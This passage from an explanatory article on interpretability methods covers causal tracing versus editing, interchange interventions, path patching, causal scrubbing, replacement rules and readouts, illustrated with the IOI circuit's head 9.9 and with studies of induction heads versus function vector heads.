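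One weakness of those figures is that edits achieved, on average, more than 96% of the possible increase at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues largely answered this objection by trying four editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2%. Tracing was slightly more useful when the editing task closely resembled tracing, with a noisy subject and the true answer as the target. The main result also held when they located facts by zeroing activations, so it applies to ablation as well as tracing.

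Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where the network carries a fact during a run, which may differ from the best place to edit that fact. They do not conclude that tracing finds the wrong place. An edit at one layer may override information that the network has accumulated over five or ten others. They tested only two models and simple facts, and warn that other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

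Later work mostly supports the separation between location and control. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work has confirmed the finding in other models, and chooses layers by their gradients instead. In *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), tracing the last token of the subject pointed to early layers in two Llama models, but editing those layers seriously damaged the models' general abilities, so the researchers edited middle layers.

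*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that how well tracing predicts editing success depends on the model. The correlation across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, both of which are language models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. In both models, ablating MLP blocks identified much the same locations as tracing, so ablation would have been a good guide to where to edit LLaDA but a poor one for Dream. The LLaDA correlation compares whole layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to choose where to edit that fact, so the two results don't contradict each other.

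Location may matter more on a finer scale. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) describes a method that edits individual neurons, and its edits were less successful when the neurons were chosen at random. Choosing ROME's layer without tracing reduced its success only slightly.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) addresses this question most directly. It argues that the value of locating a fact depends on how researchers locate it. Some methods select components that contribute strongly to the logits, and these components tend to put the fact into the form the output requires. Editing them did not remove the fact reliably, because the network still retrieved it and could express it in other ways. Editing the components that look up the fact worked much better. These more robust edits relied on a claim about what the components do, which the size of their contributions did not provide.

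The reverse inference, that a behavior is located in the components whose editing controls it, is also weak. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, the ones from which probes could best tell whether an answer was truthful. Adding a simple correction to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like good evidence that the 16 heads represent truthfulness.

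The difference disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing random sets was then often as effective as editing the chosen 16, and about as effective as training the whole model to be truthful. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of them worked equally well. Probes predicted truthfulness poorly from all five. A researcher who had edited only one of these five would have succeeded, but the success would not have been good evidence that the model represents truthfulness there.

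## Tests that show which operation a component performs

A large ablation effect shows that changing the component changes the behaviour, which Hu and colleagues call causal relevance. It does not show the component's causal role, which is what the component does to produce the behaviour. To find the role, a researcher proposes an operation and predicts from it where and when an intervention should have an effect, and which later quantities should change or stay the same. The experiment is informative if a rival account predicts a different result.

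Damage from ablating head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, fits at least three accounts of what the head does. In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", earlier heads supposedly point 9.9 to a position in the sentence, and 9.9 copies the name there, "John", to the final position. But another component might already have written "John" at the final position, so that 9.9 only passes it on. Or 9.9 might give general support, such as a steady push towards names of any kind.

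### Swapping in a value and predicting the answer

An interchange intervention replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. Physically this is the same as counterfactual ablation, but the researcher predicts a particular new answer instead of a loss of performance:

1. Write down a small causal model of the task, with a variable for whatever the component supposedly carries.
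2. Choose two inputs on which that variable has different values.
3. Run the network on one input and record the component's activation.
4. Run the network on the other input with the recorded activation inserted.
5. Make the same swap in the causal model and check whether the network gives the answer that the model gives.

*Causal Abstraction* measures how well the model describes the network by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs on which the two agree after the swap. An enabling condition that has the same value for every input fails this test because the swap changes nothing, but the toy network's relay passes.

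Wang and colleagues used swaps like these to find out what information the four S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. These heads steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, and they could do so by sending the name itself ("avoid Mary") or its position ("avoid the first name in the sentence"). The researchers took the four heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both signals differed and inserted them into the original run. The table gives the resulting logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one.

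| Signal for the repeated name's place | Name signal unchanged | Name signal from an unrelated name | Name signal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| Reversed | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

A simple sum describes all six results fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*

Here *p* is 1 if the place signal is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed, and *t* is 1, 0 or −1 for the three name columns. The formula is off by about 0.28 on average.

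With both signals reversed, the model's output favors "Mary" almost as strongly as it had favored "John". General damage would have left little preference either way. The middle column is also evidence that these heads don't carry the answer. Inserting their outputs from a sentence about two other people left 2.45 of the original 3.55 preference for "John", but would have removed most of it if the heads carried the answer.

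### Changing one connection

A swap does not show which later components use the new value. Path patching narrows this down by changing what one component, the sender, delivers to another, the receiver. In the version that Wang and colleagues introduced, it takes four runs:

1. Run the network on the original sentence and record every activation.
2. Do the same on a sentence with different names.
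3. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the other sentence. Freeze all other attention heads at their original outputs, and record what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the original sentence once more, insert only the receiver's recorded value, and let everything after it respond.

The MLP blocks recompute during the third run, so the "connection" includes any route through them. It excludes routes through other attention heads.

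The researchers used this method to find what controls the name movers' queries. A head's query is the vector it computes at the current position to decide where to attend. Patching the connection to these queries from each of four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, substantially lowered the logit difference. These are the S-inhibition heads. When the researchers patched all four connections at once, the name movers attended more to the first "Mary" and less to "John".

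They then looked further upstream for the source of the place signal. Two groups of earlier heads act at the second "Mary" and attend to the first "Mary" or to the word after it. Changing the place signal in these heads' outputs lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as changing it in the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names but not their places had less than 8% of that effect. The S-inhibition heads therefore seem to relay the place signal, although intervening on them can reverse the model's answer.

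### Resampling whatever should not matter

If an account of a component is complete, replacing anything it leaves out should not hurt performance. To test this with causal scrubbing, the researcher lists the features that each component's output supposedly depends on, then replaces the component's inputs with activations from other prompts that share those features. Everything outside the proposed account gets activations from random prompts. If performance does not drop, the listed features were enough to maintain it.

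For head 9.9, the researcher would list two features, the position the head is directed to and the name at that position. The researcher would then draw prompts that share both features but have a different shop, object and second person. A fall in performance would show that 9.9 also uses something else, such as the word "apple".

Vague accounts pass causal scrubbing too easily. If a researcher claims that head 9.9 depends on the whole sentence, there is nothing to resample and performance cannot fall. *Causal Abstraction* classes causal scrubbing with ablation studies, and it shares their main limitation, which is that it can't distinguish a component that computes a value from one that relays it. In the toy network, the outputs of the multiplying unit and the relay both depend only on the product. Replacing either output with its value on another input that has the same product changes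 nothing, so both components pass.

### Replacing the component with a written rule

A researcher who knows what a component does should be able to write a replacement for it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research that does this for induction heads. After "A B … A", an induction head raises the logit of B. It depends on an earlier head that copies information about each token to the position after it. The induction head can then attend to a position whose previous token was A and copy the B there.

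Scherlis worked with two-layer transformers that have no MLP blocks. He replaced one head's attention scores with a simple rule and compared the loss with the loss after ablating the head:

share recovered = (loss when ablated − loss with the rule) / (loss when ablated − intact loss)

If, in an invented example, the intact loss is 3.00, ablation raises it to 3.40 and the rule gives 3.14, the rule recovers 0.26 of the 0.40 increase, or 65%. A rule that always attends to the previous token recovered 99% for the earlier head. For the induction head, a rule that attends to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65%. Matching the last two tokens as well added another 10 percentage points.

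The rules therefore describe the earlier head almost completely, but about a quarter of the induction head's measured contribution depends on attention they do not capture. Ablation alone cannot measure how much of a head's contribution the rules capture. However, the rules replaced only the attention scores and left each head's trained copying weights in place.

A replacement rule must also not perform steps that the component itself doesn't perform. If a researcher replaced head 9.9 with the rule "write the name that occurs only once", the model would give the right answers whatever 9.9 normally does, because the rule itself would pick out the repeated name. A fairer rule would keep 9.9's own attention and copy whatever name it attends to.

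### Comparing what is available before and after

A researcher can distinguish a component that computes a result from one that passes it on by checking whether the result is already available in the component's input. None of the swaps so far makes this distinction. The researcher fits one simple readout, such as a weighted sum, to the component's input and another to its output, then compares how well each predicts the result. In the toy network, this would identify the relay, because its input is already the product.

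The readout has to be too weak to multiply, because otherwise it could compute the product itself from the toy network's inputs. Later components may not use the information it finds, so the researcher still has to remove or change that information and see whether they respond.

For an attention head, the test should check what is readable before the head acts in at least two positions, the name's own position and the end of the sentence. "John" is already readable at its own position, so head 9.9 does not create the name. If 9.9 moves the name, the name should become readable at the end of the sentence only after 9.9 and the other name mover heads have acted.

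A variant of this test measures how a component's output changes the model's answers across many inputs. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* applies it to the heads behind off-by-one addition, which are thought to write an instruction to add one. The researchers added the heads' output to the network's activations and recorded, for each of ten input digits, how the logit of each possible answer changed. A head that wrote a finished answer would raise the logit of the same digit every time. Together, the heads instead raised the logit of the digit one above the input, and each head contributed a different part of this pattern. This is good evidence that the heads write a function, but not that they also infer it from the examples.

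### The tests applied to head 9.9

The table shows the expected result of each test under each of the three accounts. Backup heads would offset some of the changes, so a researcher should measure those changes along head 9.9's direct connection to the logits.

| Test | 9.9 moves the name it is pointed to | 9.9 passes on an answer already at the end | 9.9 gives general support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert its output from a sentence in which John, not Mary, is repeated | Shift towards "Mary" | Shift towards "Mary" | No change |
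| Change only the signals that steer its attention | Shift towards "Mary" | No change | No change |
| Resample everything it reads except the pointer and the name there | Little change | Contribution lost | Little change |
| Keep its attention but write a plain copy of the attended word | Little change | Contribution lost | Support lost |
| Read out the answer at the end, before and after it acts | Appears afterwards | Present beforehand | Same before and after |

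The second row has the best evidence. When Wang and colleagues reversed both signals from the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended to the first "Mary" and copied that name instead, which neither rival explains. The copying weights described earlier support the fourth row, although the researchers did not put the plain copies back into a run.

The main experiments do not include the readout in the last row. For the first row, the experiments used sentences with three unrelated names, which can reveal a loss but not a shift to a particular name. Most of the attention results also describe the name movers as a group rather than head 9.9 alone. The claim that 9.9 moves a name is still well supported, because the attention and copying results would be an odd coincidence if either rival explanation were true.

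### Induction heads and in-context learning

Researchers have used ablation to link induction heads, which perform a well-understood operation, to the much broader ability of in-context learning, but this link is disputed. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

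"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" identified induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where word pairs memorized in training don't help predict the next token. It measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. Once induction heads had formed, the loss was about 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token, so the geometric mean of the probability the model gave the correct token was about 1.5 times as high there as at the 50th.

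"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in small models at different stages of training. Each ablation set the head's output to zero and froze the attention patterns of later heads, so it affected what information later heads moved but not where they attended. In models without MLP blocks, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. For most other heads, ablation increased in-context learning. The researchers think this is because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from the context.

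Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence as strong for small models without MLP blocks and weaker for small models with them. They noted that in small models with MLP blocks, removing a head can shift the input to some neurons and break them even if the head has no meaningful role. They had no ablations for large models, where their evidence was mainly correlational.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports evidence about the operation itself. A one-layer transformer normally cannot form induction heads, because these need an earlier head to supply the previous token. When the researchers changed the architecture so that every head could use the previous token directly, one-layer models showed the large improvement in in-context learning that they otherwise lack.

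Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function vector heads carry a representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as translation. They then inserted the average into prompts with shuffled example answers and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer. The average comes from prompts with many different answers, so it can identify the task but not the answer to the current question.

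Induction heads and function vector heads hardly overlap. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score included none of the top 2% by function vector score, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. A researcher who removes the top 10% of heads by induction score will therefore also remove many function vector heads.

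Yin and Steinhardt controlled for overlap between induction heads and function vector heads by sparing the top 2% of each kind when they ablated the other. They replaced the outputs of 1–20% of a model's heads with their mean values, then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, and the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used.

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Loss difference between early and late tokens |
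|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing top function vector heads | About the same fall as for random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger effect in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function vector heads, sparing top induction heads | Substantial fall | Smaller effect |

Without the control, ablating induction heads clearly hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads. Much of that damage must have come from heads that scored highly on both measures.

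Induction heads matter for predicting later tokens better than earlier ones, and function vector heads matter for doing a task from examples. This is a double dissociation, so a single shared resource cannot explain it. It also resolves much of the apparent conflict with the earlier paper. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the most important difference between the two studies. Model size also contributes to the conflict, since the two groups of heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model.

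The comparison somewhat favors function vector heads because it measures few-shot answers. The researchers chose these heads for their causal effect on few-shot tasks, but chose induction heads for their attention on random tokens. Using different tasks to choose and test the heads prevents simple circularity but does not remove this advantage. Sparing heads with high scores on both selection measures from ablation also leaves unclear how much those heads contribute through induction.

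Another experiment by Yin and Steinhardt gives some evidence of what function vector heads do, which the ablations do not show. Adding the heads' combined average output for a task to prompts with shuffled answers restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, though not in Pythia-2.8B. The heads' output is therefore often enough to specify the task. Whether the heads infer the task from the examples or relay it from earlier components remains open.

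The training history of function vector heads suggests a link with induction. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared about 1,000 steps into training, and function vector heads at around step 16,000 of 143,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, while no head changed from a function vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help heads learn the more complex operation later. They also consider whether these heads do both jobs, but removing function vector heads with low induction scores was still very damaging, which is hard to reconcile with that idea.

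Later work found the same split, but its size depended on how the model was built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations in a 3-billion-parameter comparison of a standard transformer, a model grown during training by duplicating its layers, and a model that ran some of its layers twice. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the loss difference. But when the researchers removed a larger share of heads, losing induction heads hurt both measures more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one.

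The effect of ablation also depends on the task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing all the induction heads reduced two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to chance at predicting synthetic sequences. Zeroing the same number of random heads had little effect. This fits the other results if predicting these sequences depends on finding earlier repetitions. However, the random heads do not control for overlap between induction heads and function vector heads.

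Even a correct label may not describe a head's role on a new task. Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the random-token test and also match words across languages. The IOI circuit contains induction heads, but Wang and colleagues found that later heads use their output as a signal of where the repeated name first appeared, not as a prediction of the next word. The random-token test therefore does not show what a head contributes to few-shot learning.

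### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Interchange interventions become less informative when researchers can freely choose how the network's activations map to the variables in their causal model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different hidden activations. The mapping can then act much like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations, computes what the algorithm would do after the swap, and supplies activations that make the network give that answer.

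In practice, Sutter and colleagues used flexible correspondences to reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy on IOI in language models with random weights. They also matched the IOI algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, although neither kind of model can do the task. As training progressed, simpler correspondences were enough for a perfect score, so the simplicity of the correspondence may be more informative about a network than the score.

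The proof does not apply if the correspondence is restricted to linear functions, but that restriction assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly, which is not always true. The researchers know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. A practical safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained network and disregard any success that also occurs there. The problem hardly affects swaps of whole heads, such as those in the IOI circuit, because they don't require a fitted correspondence, though they can still succeed through a hidden pathway.

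Explanations may not be unique even without such flexibility. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that many algorithms can align with the same network. More than one circuit can also pass the same test, as the IOI circuits with and without backup heads did.

New inputs can sometimes separate explanations that agree on the original ones. In every standard IOI sentence, the repeated name is also the subject of the last clause, so a model that avoids repeated names and a model that avoids the subject would give the same answers. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the other name, as in "Mary and John went to the store. John had a good day. Mary gave the apple to". A model that simply avoided the subject would still answer "John". Instead, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from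 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned Mary instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time, so the extra length did not cause the errors.
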